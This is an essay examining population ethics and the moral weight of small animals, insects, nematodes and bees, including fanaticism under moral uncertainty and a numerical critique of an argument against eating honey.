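Some defenders of the total view say that the repugnant conclusion has little bearing on what anyone should do. If a life barely worth living contains a hundredth of the welfare of an excellent one, it would take more than a trillion such lives to exceed the total welfare of ten billion excellent ones, and the Earth probably can't support that many people. Crowding might also reduce everyone's welfare so much that the total fell. Governments would also have to control how many children people had.

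In *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, O'Brien (2024) argues that this defence fails for small animals, which need few resources and whose breeding people can control. A person eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so one person's food would feed 600 mice. O'Brien assumes, by analogy with Rethink Priorities' figures for pigs and chickens, that a mouse's welfare range is a quarter of a human's. At any moment, 600 happy mice would then have as much welfare as 150 equally fortunate people. The mice would have more total welfare than the one person who could live on the same food unless a mouse's welfare range were less than a six-hundredth of a human's.

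O'Brien also answers Sebo's practical doubts. Keepers could limit breeding so that no young starved, and mice are similar enough to us that we can judge with some confidence whether they are happy. Food for a mouse costs about £7 a year, so a committed believer in the total view could start a colony without waiting for others to agree.

These figures leave out housing and care, which may cost far more than food. A welfare range also measures how happy a mouse could be, and a caged mouse may be much less happy than that. But the margin is a factor of 150, so a defender of the total view can't dismiss the case as a fantasy.

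A world devoted to mice would have no music, philosophy or wild animals, and few other species. If human pleasures are so great that people produce more welfare than mice from the same resources, the total view instead favours covering the wilderness with people, which also leaves little room for other species. O'Brien finds neither world appealing and suspects we need a richer theory of what makes a population good.

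Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, takes a more extreme case from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*. A character engineers a gnat, the yayfly, that spends its few hours of adult life in ecstasy. The larvae eat kelp, and the adults are female clones that emerge already pregnant, so the swarm sustains itself. Schwitzgebel supposes that an insectarium could produce a hundred million yayflies a day for the cost of sustaining one person. He gives a 0.1 percent chance that yayflies are sentient, and assumes that if they are, each enjoys a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime. Over a human lifespan, rounded up to 100,000 days, the expected pleasure is

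0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000 human lifetimes

(Schwitzgebel gives the answer as a thousand, which looks like a mistake.) The same resources would sustain only one human lifetime. Sebo's worry about miserable insects doesn't apply, because the designer has eliminated the misery.

Schwitzgebel suggests that anyone who thinks it wrong to put yayflies before people should consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken. A reader commented that rejecting utilitarianism isn't enough to avoid putting yayflies first, because that conclusion also seems to follow if pleasure is good for whoever feels it, promoting welfare is important, and more welfare is better.

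The simplest way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that we have any reason to create happy beings. The philosopher Jan Narveson took this view of humans. He held that making existing people happier is good, but that it is morally neutral whether extra happy people are born. This view removes the reason to create yayflies, but it doesn't address insects that already exist. Another problem is that if only beings alive at the time of a decision count, a plan to breed a billion miserable hens next year does no harm that matters.

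### Whether small benefits can outweigh a large one

When deciding whom to help, one can limit which benefits may be added together. Most people would save one person's life rather than cure any number of mild headaches. Philosophers call this kind of view limited aggregation, because numbers count in some comparisons but not in others. If saving a bee matters as little as curing a mild headache when compared with saving a person, then perhaps no number of bees could outweigh a person.

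Lohmar's *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (2025) develops this argument and then rejects it. It concerns species whose lifetime welfare range is several orders of magnitude smaller than ours. Bees would probably fall into this group even with Rethink Priorities' median of 0.071, because a worker bee typically lives for weeks or months.

Lohmar asks us to imagine a being with a welfare range so large that saving its life does a million times as much good as the greatest benefit we could give a human. With the same resources, we could give that benefit to a billion humans, which would do a thousand times as much good as saving the being. If no number of tiny benefits can outweigh a vastly larger one, we should still save the being. Lohmar thinks this conclusion is clearly wrong. His judgement is hard to attribute to self-interest, since no such beings exist as far as we know.

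One could reply that human lives are above some fixed threshold of importance and bees' lives are below it. Lohmar finds this suspiciously convenient, and points out that the greater beings would presumably set the threshold above us.

He also argues from fairness. We could almost always use our money to save human lives, so if no number of bees can outweigh a person, we should never spend anything on bees, however much good it would do. Perhaps we shouldn't even take a minute to let a bee out of a window, because the minutes add up.

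Lohmar tentatively proposes that one benefit can help outweigh another if it is large enough compared with the other, either in absolute terms or relative to the most its recipient could ever have.

| Many of these | Against one of these | Can enough of them outweigh it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing a person's mild headache | Saving a human life | No | The benefit is small on both measures |
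| Curing a person's mild headache | Saving a bee's life | Yes | Lohmar assumes that the two are about equal in absolute terms |
| Saving a human life | Saving the greater being's life | Yes | A life is everything to the human |
| Saving a bee's life | Saving a human life | Yes | A life is everything to the bee |

In this form, limited aggregation still allows enough bees to outweigh a person. It excludes only the bees' minor discomforts from the total. Someone who prefers the stricter form has to accept that the greater being's life would outweigh any number of human lives.

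The relative measure is the part of the proposal most open to doubt. A sceptic may accept that a bee can have nothing better than its own life and still think that the bee's whole life has little value. Lohmar calls his conclusion very preliminary and doesn't say how many bees it would take.

### Goods that no quantity can match

John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are higher than others, and Parfit came to think that nothing lesser could make up for losing the best things in life. Philosophers call such goods lexically superior, because they are ranked the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same. If great music is lexically superior to anything an ant enjoys, no number of happy ants can be better than one flourishing human.

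O'Brien notes that the strong form of this view makes a single life with the higher pleasures better than any number of lives without them. The lives without them would include those of contented dogs and apes, and of children who die before they can enjoy these pleasures. Parfit and Jacob Nebel have proposed subtler versions to avoid results like this. Lohmar raises another difficulty: greater beings might have goods lexically superior to ours, but few people would give those beings absolute priority.

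Lexical views also seem more plausible for pleasure than for pain. One might believe that no number of contented ants is worth as much as one life that includes listening to Mozart. It is harder to believe that such a life would justify any amount of animal agony.

A cruder version ranks species instead of goods. Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, describe a rule that compares populations by the welfare of the humans in them and considers animals only to break ties. They acknowledge that it is speciesist. Under this rule, sparing one person a headache would take priority over sparing every animal on Earth from torture.

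### Average and critical-level views

On the average view, the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level, and we calculate a population's value by subtracting that level from each member's welfare and adding up the results. If the same individuals will exist whatever we do, both views rank outcomes as the total view does. They can therefore avoid the total view's extreme conclusions about how many insects there should be, but not its conclusions about improving the lives of existing insects.

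| View | 8 billion people at 100 | 10 quadrillion ants at 0.0001 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 billion | 1 trillion | Ants |
| Critical level of 1 | 792 billion | About −10 quadrillion | People |
| Average, if nobody else ever exists | 100 | 0.0001 | People |
| Average, if 5 × 10²⁰ other lives average zero | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Ants |

The last row is the realistic one for the average view, which averages welfare over everyone who ever lives. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, estimate that at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived in the past 500 million years. Most small animals live briefly and die young, so their average welfare is probably close to zero. Any population we could add on Earth would barely change the average across so many lives, and the change would depend almost entirely on the total welfare added. The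 average view then favours the ants for much the same reason as the total view. If past animals had slightly bad lives on average, as Tarsney and Thomas think plausible, even adding ants with slightly less bad lives would raise the average.

The background population remains large even if simple animals count for less. Counting only past mammals, and weighting them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, Tarsney and Thomas still get about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population. One could instead ignore the past and average only over beings that our choices might affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. They add that two people who follow this rule with the same information can end up with a result that both consider worse than one they could have had.

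The critical-level view avoids the rebugnant conclusion, but with a critical level of 1, each happy ant with a welfare of 0.0001 makes the world worse by 0.9999. A person in torment, with a welfare of −100, makes it worse by 101. The view therefore implies that it would be better to create one tormented person than 102 happy ants.

Setting the critical level for ants at zero removes this result but brings back the repugnant conclusion. Cato and Ishida prove that if humans and animals have different critical levels and neither is negative, a critical-level view avoids the animal version of the repugnant conclusion only if it sometimes ranks a miserable human life above any sufficiently large number of animal lives worth living. They think it is probably better to accept this ranking than the repugnant conclusion, although it is hard to see why a happy ant should make the world worse.

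### Being unsure which population theory is right

All of these views have serious problems, so it is reasonable to be unsure which is right. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, consider someone who handles this uncertainty by maximising expected moral value, which is expected choiceworthiness applied to the value of populations. They find that when populations are large enough, this person follows the total view or something close to it, even if they think the total view is probably false.

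One of their examples compares four people at a welfare of 50 with sixteen people at 25.

| | Four people at 50 | Sixteen people at 25 | Gain from choosing the sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average view | 50 | 25 | −25 |
| Total view | 200 | 400 | +200 |

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 in the average view and 0.01 in the total view. Choosing the sixteen then has an expected gain of

0.99 × (−25) + 0.01 × 200 = −22.75

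so they should choose the four. Now make both populations a hundred times larger, so that the choice is between 400 people and 1,600. The averages stay the same, but the difference between the totals grows to 20,000:

0.99 × (−25) + 0.01 × 20,000 = 175.25

The larger population now ranks higher, even though the person is 99 percent sure that it is worse. A lower credence in the total view only means that the populations must be larger before this happens.

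The result assumes that the theories share a common scale that doesn't change as the populations grow, which rules out some ways of comparing units between theories. It also assumes that the theories give numerical values, with no incomparable outcomes or cyclical rankings. Finally, it assumes that no rival theory in which the person has some credence has stakes that grow as fast as those of the total view.

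Critical-level views don't meet this last condition, because their values also grow with every life added. Greaves and Ord show that credence in several such views works like credence in a single one whose critical level is the weighted average of theirs. The total view is included, with a critical level of zero. Greaves and Ord think this refinement makes little difference when the extra people would have good lives, but warn that it could reverse the result if those lives were mediocre.

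The reversal happens very easily for insects. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 in the total view and 0.01 in a critical level of 1 for every species. The combined critical level is 0.01, a hundred times the welfare of the ant in the example. Ten quadrillion happy ants then have a value of about −99 trillion, so the person should go to great lengths to prevent them from existing. Uncertainty about population ethics can therefore count heavily for or against creating happy insects, depending on a critical level that nobody knows how to set.

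Greaves and Ord also calculate whether real populations are large enough for the total view to prevail. They suppose that humanity will last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, and that the present generation could give up 0.1 percent of its welfare to reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Someone split between the total view and the view that only existing people count should then make the sacrifice if their credence in the total view is more than about 1 percent of their credence in the other view. This assumes that both views value an existing person's welfare equally, and some other ways of comparing the theories might give a different result.

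They think nobody who knows the state of the debate should have a credence much below 1 percent in the total and critical-level views combined, so they compare cases like this to insuring a house against an unlikely loss. Their result also holds for far smaller credences if the populations are large enough, and they accept that this may be a reason to modify the expected value rule in extreme cases.

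## Small probabilities of enormous stakes

Multiplying probabilities by stakes leads to strange conclusions when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying. But if he gives the promise even a one in a quadrillion chance of being kept, its expected value is 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than his wallet.

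In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you an enormous reward if you hand over your wallet, and you do so because there is a tiny chance he is telling the truth. Handing over the wallet is an example of fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of enormous value outweigh any certain, moderate good. Some people who work on animal welfare think it is the same mistake to put worms ahead of humans because of a small chance that worms can suffer.

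### From insects to bacteria

The more beings there are, the smaller the probability of sentience the argument can work with. Vasco Grilo (2025) uses estimates of 10²¹ nematode worms and 10³⁰ bacteria in *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*. Suppose each being would count for a millionth of a human if it were sentient, the same figure stipulated for insects.

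| Beings | Number | Human equivalents if sentient | Credence above which they outweigh eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 10¹⁹ | 10¹³ | 8 in 10,000 |
| Nematodes | 10²¹ | 10¹⁵ | 8 in a million |
| Bacteria | 10³⁰ | 10²⁴ | 8 in a quadrillion |

It is clearly fanatical to put bacteria first because of a one-in-a-trillion chance that they are sentient. Someone who thinks insects are 10 percent likely to be sentient isn't being fanatical, because 10 percent isn't a tiny probability. Nematodes fall somewhere in between.

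The argument for giving moral weight to nematodes is harder to dismiss than the promise of Pascal's mugger. The mugger can promise a reward of any size, so a sensible victim trusts him less as the promise grows. But nobody invented the number of nematodes to support this argument, and that number doesn't affect how likely it is that a nematode can feel.

### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to reject. In its example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works with a probability of only 0.999. He then keeps offering further swaps, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

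| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 10⁻²¹ |

Every trade looks like a bargain, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 has given up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night. There are three ways to respond:

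- Accept every trade. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Refuse a trade somewhere along the way. This is timidity, because at that point no increase in the prize, however vast, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

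The particular numbers in the story don't matter. If people are never timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slight fall in probability. A long enough series of slight falls leads from certainty to any probability above zero. By transitivity, the final long shot is better than the certain good at the start.

A well-known problem with giving up transitivity is that someone who likes each ticket better than the last, but prefers the first to the 50,000th, would pay a little for every trade and then pay again to get her original ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas say little about this option and are not inclined to accept it, but they think it is fair to become more confident in it after seeing the problems with the other two.

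### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than a certain, smaller one. In his main example, you can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria, or to research on how minds might run on an exotic form of matter in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

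He admits that this seems absurd, but doesn't trust the reaction because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as ready to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million.

Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to inconsistency. Suppose someone thinks that a one in a billion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 100 lives for certain, but that the same chance of a large enough prize is better than saving one life for certain. If we multiply both the one life and that prize by 100, her preference reverses, although the choice has the same structure.

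She could avoid this by saying that no prize at odds of one in a billion is better than even the smallest certain good. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as we like, such that no benefit at the lower one is better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one.

His strongest arguments concern events that nobody can change. On the total view, the value of an outcome includes everything that has ever happened, including how well life went in ancient Egypt. Some theories that reject fanaticism imply that the right choice between two charities today can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Others avoid this but still make the choice depend on how uncertain we are about their happiness.

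This follows from stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose there is an even chance that the value of the past falls short of some level, but only a one in ten million chance that it falls short by less than one unit. A certain gain of one unit then has a one in ten million chance of lifting the total past that level. A gamble with a one in a million chance of a huge prize has about a one in two million chance of doing so. If our uncertainty is spread widely enough for this to hold at every level, the gamble dominates the certain gain.

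Wilkinson then supposes that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and that years of archaeology would remove it. An opponent of fanaticism would have to prefer the gamble until the archaeologists finish, even though she knows she will reject it whatever they find.

Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with recklessness too. The St Petersburg gamble offers a half chance of 2 units of value, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore worth more than any of its possible outcomes, so a winner should always give up her winnings to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a problem like this unless it violates an even more compelling principle.

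Reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite good above every finite one. Because 10²¹ nematodes are still a finite number, a consistent fanatic would give priority over them to whatever had the best chance of producing infinite value, which might be Wilkinson's research on exotic matter. So while fanaticism may defeat the case for putting humans first, it doesn't support putting nematodes first either.

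### What the escapes cost

The simplest way to avoid extreme conclusions is to ignore very small probabilities. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton recommends treating them as zero, however much is at stake. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that this lets us refuse Pascal's mugger but doesn't defeat the case for prioritizing the distant future. A sensibly low threshold for ignoring probabilities may therefore rule out fewer surprising conclusions than its supporters hope.

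Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that the effect of a threshold also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 percent and someone has a credence of 0.5 percent that nematodes are sentient. Taken as a single possibility, their sentience counts. But she could divide it among ten theories of consciousness, each with a credence of 0.05 percent, and ignore all ten.

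Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ignores the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes instead of individual possibilities. Strangely, it still implies that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

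Monton also argues that people live only once and make too few choices to expect long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and over that many gambles even fanatical ones eventually succeed. This reply works for independent gambles, but sacrifices for nematodes aren't independent, because they all fail if nematodes aren't sentient.

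Another way to avoid this conclusion is to put a limit on value. If the suffering of worms could never be worse in total than the suffering of a billion people, adding more worms would eventually make no difference. But such a limit would have to apply to all suffering, so if worms had already brought the world close to it, torturing another million people would make things hardly any worse. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, since additional years of misery don't seem to become less bad.

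Putting a limit on total value doesn't rule out betting on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was also excellent. Its citizens must choose between a modest benefit for everyone alive if the past was good and a modest benefit for a few people if the historians are wrong. If the past was good, the world is already so close to the limit that benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. The citizens may therefore have to bet that the historians are wrong, even though that is unlikely.

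Risk aversion justifies refusing fewer gambles on tiny chances of enormous value than one might expect. On a leading theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, cautious people give less weight to small chances of good outcomes. They might square the probabilities, for instance, so that one in a million counts as one in a trillion. The prize then has to be a million times larger before they accept, but if value has no limit, some prize is always large enough.

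When the stakes are suffering, risk aversion strengthens the argument about animals. A risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst outcome, in which enormous numbers of nematodes are suffering and nobody has helped them. Only someone who is risk-seeking about terrible outcomes would give that possibility less weight than its probability. Someone might instead dislike the risk of wasting her own efforts, but that concern is about her record rather than the amount of suffering.

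Christian Tarsney has explored using only stochastic dominance to choose between options, a much weaker requirement than maximizing expected value. When a certain benefit and a long shot are considered in isolation, neither usually dominates the other, so the rule permits either. But nobody knows how much welfare there is in the universe, partly because nobody knows how many planets have life. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty is wide enough for many long shots to dominate, including, according to Wilkinson, ones with a probability as low as one in a billion. The rule lets people refuse the mugger if the odds are bad enough, but it may still require them to accept many gambles that look fanatical.

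*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality. It suggests that people who share them should instead accept incomplete preferences, so that in some cases they prefer neither the long shot nor the certain good. Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), arguing that people may set decision theory aside when it gives bad results, since they managed without it for almost all of history. Both responses seem reasonable as descriptions of where multiplying probabilities by stakes stops being reliable, but a donor choosing between bed nets and worms would still need another way to decide.

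### One fanatical theory is enough

A person might reject fanaticism but give a small credence to a moral theory with enormous stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. The robot can see one collapsed person in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is an even chance that they are at home. Under utilitarianism, the robot should go left, because it would save two people there on average. Under a theory based on strict duties, it must save the person it can see.

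| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Strict duties (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is 99 percent confident in the theory on which it should go left. Szabo and colleagues prove that this can always happen under expected choiceworthiness. For any theories a person starts with and any credence, however small, there are further theories that would determine how her options rank, even with a combined credence no higher than that.

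They propose two alternatives. The first discards the highest and lowest evaluations of each act, up to a chosen share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. If that share is 10 percent, theories with a combined credence of 10 percent or less can't dominate the result through extreme evaluations, though theories with slightly more can. The second uses the median evaluation, which prevents any theory with a credence below one half from dominating in the same way. But a theory with more than half the credence then determines every result, however seriously wrong the act is according to the other theories.

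Discarding extremes has much the same drawback as a probability threshold, because a tiny difference in credence can matter more than seems plausible. In the earlier example, Harry is choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal. Suppose he discards 10 percent at each end. If his credence in animal equality is 0.10, he ignores that view and eats the chicken. If his credence is 0.11, the view counts in full, the chicken scores about −1,001 and he has to abstain.

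Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar result without assuming any particular way of comparing theories. Suppose each of a person's theories ranks options by their expected value on its own scale, and she ranks them by expected value on hers. Suppose also that she never goes against her theories when they agree. Then her scale must be a weighted sum of theirs:

*u* = *α*₁*u*₁ + *α*₂*u*₂ + …

Here *u* is her scale, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the theories' scales, and the weights *α*₁ and *α*₂ are positive. If either theory puts no upper limit on value, the sum has none either, and she must be reckless even if she is almost certain that value is limited. She can avoid this by following only her favourite theory, or by agreeing with Weatherson that moral doubts shouldn't guide her choices, but those positions have the problems described earlier.

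### The dispute over nematodes

In 2025 Grilo applied this kind of calculation to organisms including nematodes, plants and bacteria. Rethink Priorities had never published a welfare range for nematodes, but one of its early spreadsheets contained data on them. Grilo took the results for two of the project's nine models from that spreadsheet and set the other seven to zero to get a lower bound. He used Rethink Priorities' estimate of a 6.8 percent chance that nematodes are sentient, and guessed 0.46 percent for plants and bacteria.

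| Organisms | Number | Welfare range, adjusted for probability of sentience | Total relative to all humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 10¹³ | 0.000029 | 0.035 |
| Farmed shrimp | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 0.0156 | 0.44 |
| Nematodes | 10²¹ | 0.0033 | 400 million |
| Bacteria | 10³⁰ | 0.000039 | 4.7 quadrillion |

Grilo thinks the true welfare ranges of nematodes and bacteria are much smaller than this. His own estimate for a nematode is about 0.0000065, which still makes the combined welfare range of all nematodes 800,000 times humanity's. He has also calculated that charities have much larger effects on soil nematodes, mites and springtails than on the people or farmed animals they are trying to help. Saving people's lives, for example, increases the demand for farmland, which changes how many animals live in the soil. Whether that change is good or bad depends on whether those animals have lives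 worth living, which is also uncertain.

Fischer and Duffy, who worked on the original estimates, objected that the method was never meant for organisms without a complex brain. Fischer had thought of adult insects as the limit, and included silkworms only to see what the models would imply. Duffy said the spreadsheet came from an early draft, written before the team had settled on a method.

In both models Grilo used, a nematode has a higher welfare range than a shrimp if both are sentient. In one of the models, a bacterium scores 0.07, about a quarter of the shrimp's score. A method that gives these results doesn't measure how much such organisms can feel.

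Fischer also denied that the method automatically produces high figures. Suppose a model uses 80 traits, nematodes are likely to have five of the simplest, and "likely" means an average probability of 0.875. With a 0.5 percent chance of sentience, a nematode's welfare range is

0.005 × 0.875 × 5/80 = 0.00027

Laing asked why Fischer had chosen 0.5 percent when Rethink Priorities' own figure was 6.8 percent, which gives 0.0037. Duffy had already told Grilo that the 6.8 percent came largely from her off-the-cuff judgement about what "probably not sentient" meant. The other researchers had put the chance below 1 or 2 percent, and she now thought it should be much lower.

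| Probability of sentience | Welfare range | Multiplied by 10²¹ nematodes | Relative to eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 percent | 0.0037 | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 460 million times |
| 0.5 percent | 0.00027 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 34 million times |

Anyone who multiplies the probability of sentience by the welfare at stake will rank nematodes above humanity whether the probability is 6.8 percent or 0.5 percent. With the other figures unchanged, humanity comes out ahead only if the probability is below about one in seven billion. Nematodes still come out ahead if welfare is proportional to the number of neurons. The best-studied nematode has about 300 neurons, and if the others are similar, the expected total for nematodes is about 30 times humanity's at 6.8 percent and about twice humanity's at 0.5 percent.

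Fischer and Duffy's more important reply is that nobody has to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. Fischer pointed out that people can use the welfare ranges without maximising expected value, and he assumed that many users have some way of avoiding Pascal's mugging. Duffy said she rejects any approach to moral uncertainty that lets one fanatical theory dominate. She declined to put a number on the probability that nematodes are sentient, but thought it low enough that acting on it would mean succumbing to Pascal's mugging.

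### Where to draw the line

Grilo asked what principle justifies including silkworms or flies but excluding nematodes. By his account, Rethink Priorities gave silkworms an 8.2 percent chance of sentience, only 1.2 times its figure for nematodes. (Duffy's median for silkworms is 3.9 percent, so 8.2 percent is presumably the mean.) Fischer answered that the method shouldn't apply where the probability is "extremely low", and acknowledged that the team had no precise cut-off.

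Probability alone isn't a good way to draw the line. Even 0.5 percent is one chance in 200, and most people would want to know about a risk that large before an operation. To compare nematodes with the mugger, someone would need to be far more confident that the worms feel nothing, and the evidence hardly justifies that. Andrews (2024) points out that nematodes have short-term and long-term memory, learn by association, and respond more slowly to heat when given morphine. Even Birch, who discounts their most suggestive behaviour, calls them an investigation priority.

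Anatomy provides a better line. Adult insects have a central complex, the structure on which Birch bases his case for their sentience, and researchers have not shown that nematodes have an equivalent. This fits Fischer's view that adult insects are the limit of his method, and it explains why flies are included and nematodes are not. The line also excludes silkworms, mealworms and black soldier fly larvae, because an insect larva's central complex is not fully developed. Fischer's book leaves larvae out. But insect farms mostly raise larvae, so a charity that relies on this line can't use the figures for adult flies to measure the suffering on those farms.

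The line shows where the method stops being informative, and Grilo is right to insist that whatever falls beyond it may still count. A charity that leaves nematodes out of its calculation treats their welfare as zero, and no study has found that it is zero.

Giving moral weight to insects but none to worms would not restore ordinary priorities. Grilo repeated his calculation using neuron-based weights that fit Fischer's book, and gave no weight to animals with fewer neurons than those the book covers. This excluded nematodes but not ants and termites, and he found that the effects of GiveWell's recommended charities on those insects were still about 84,000 times as large as their effects on people. Anyone who wants to fund malaria prevention for the sake of the people it saves needs a reason not to maximise expected value, and has to accept the drawbacks of the alternative they choose.

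## Long chains of contested premises: the case of honey

The case for nematodes multiplies a small probability by an enormous number. Other arguments reach equally surprising conclusions without any small probabilities, by combining several premises that each seem fairly plausible. One of these, the 2025 essay *Don't Eat Honey* by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, concludes that honey is by far the worst of the commonly eaten animal products, worse even than eggs or foie gras. The essay gives figures for most of its premises, and many readers checked them.

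### The calculation

The argument needs five premises:

1. A kilogram of honey takes over 200,000 days of bee life to produce, while a kilogram of chicken takes 23 days of chicken life.
2. Eating honey causes those bee-days, so people who eat less of it reduce the number of farmed bees.
3. Farmed bees have bad lives. They live for only a few weeks, about 30 percent of hives die each winter, and bees endure hunger, parasites, transport and inspections that crush some of them.
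4. A bee suffers 7 percent as intensely as a human by Rethink Priorities' median estimate, or about 15 percent by its mean.
5. Suffering adds up across individuals, so a great deal of mild suffering can be worse than a little severe suffering.

Dividing 200,000 by 23 gives about 8,700 bee-days for every chicken-day. The essay assumes that a bee's life is a tenth as unpleasant as a chicken's, and then adjusts for how intensely each animal feels. With Rethink Priorities' medians of 0.071 for bees and 0.332 for chickens, a kilogram of honey is worse than a kilogram of chicken by a factor of

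8,700 × 0.1 × (0.071 / 0.332) ≈ 190

The essay's figure is "over 500". A ratio of 500 would require bees to feel more than half as intensely as chickens, but the medians imply about a fifth. Multiplying 8,700 by 0.07 gives about 610, so the author may have failed to adjust for the milder life and forgotten that a chicken's welfare range is also lower than a human's. The essay also treats the 7 percent as a measure of how intensely bees suffer, although that number includes a discount for the chance that they feel nothing. Neither mistake changes the conclusion about honey, since 190 is still a very large ratio.

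A second calculation assumes that a day as a bee is as unpleasant as a day of boring lectures, and that a bee feels 15 percent as much as a person. On those assumptions, a kilogram of honey would be as bad as 30,000 days of lectures, or about 82 years.

### Which inputs decide the ranking

The essay's most striking figure, the number of bee-days needed to make a kilogram of honey, is roughly right if bees live four months on average, counting the long-lived winter bees. By a common estimate, a worker bee makes a twelfth of a teaspoon of honey in her life, or about 0.57 grams, so a kilogram takes the lifetime output of nearly 1,800 bees. At four months each, that comes to about 210,000 bee-days. But the argument that bees' lives are bad relies on bees living only a few weeks. At six weeks each, the total falls to 74,000.

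A beekeeper who replied to the essay doubted the figure for another reason, having collected 30 pounds of honey in one week. If one colony of 50,000 bees made that honey, each kilogram took about 26,000 bee-days, though this estimate uses a good week and excludes the months when a colony makes no surplus.

Other inputs change the result more. A chicken has roughly 220 million neurons and a bee about a million, so weighting animals by neuron count makes a bee's day count 1/220 as much as a chicken's, before the allowance for a milder life. Another commenter, considering how farmers treat chickens raised for meat, thought it reasonable to rate a bee's life 0.1 percent as bad as a chicken's instead of 10 percent.

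Several readers also objected to comparing the foods by the kilogram, because nobody replaces a 200-gram steak with 200 grams of honey. One estimated that an average serving of honey is 10 to 30 grams. The last column below compares 20 grams of honey with 200 grams of chicken.

| Inputs | Honey relative to chicken, per kilogram | Honey relative to chicken, per portion |
|---|---|---|
| The essay's inputs, with median welfare ranges | 190 | 19 |
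| The same, but bees live six weeks | 69 | 7 |
| The same as the first row, but weighted by neurons | 4 | 0.4 |
| The same as the first row, but a bee's life is 0.1 percent as bad | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Weighted by neurons, and a bee's life is 0.1 percent as bad | 0.04 | 0.004 |

No single change makes chicken worse than honey per kilogram. Per portion, either neuron weighting or the lower estimate of how bad a bee's life is makes chicken worse, and both together make it 250 times worse. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how steeply feeling increases with brain size and how unpleasant a bee's ordinary day is, and there is very little evidence about either. The essay's 10 percent figure is a guess that its author considers conservative, and it matters far more than whether the number of bee-days is 200,000 or 74,000.

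### Habryka's list and the factual errors

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented there that 15 percent of a human's suffering was too high by many orders of magnitude. He had read Rethink Priorities' report and argued about it for hours before reaching that view. He then listed the steps in the reasoning that he found doubtful:

- Utilitarianism of the kind that counts only pleasure and pain is the right foundation for ethics.
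- Rethink Priorities' method is a reasonable way of estimating how much animals feel.
- The extreme result can stand, although reasonable adjustments would make it less extreme.
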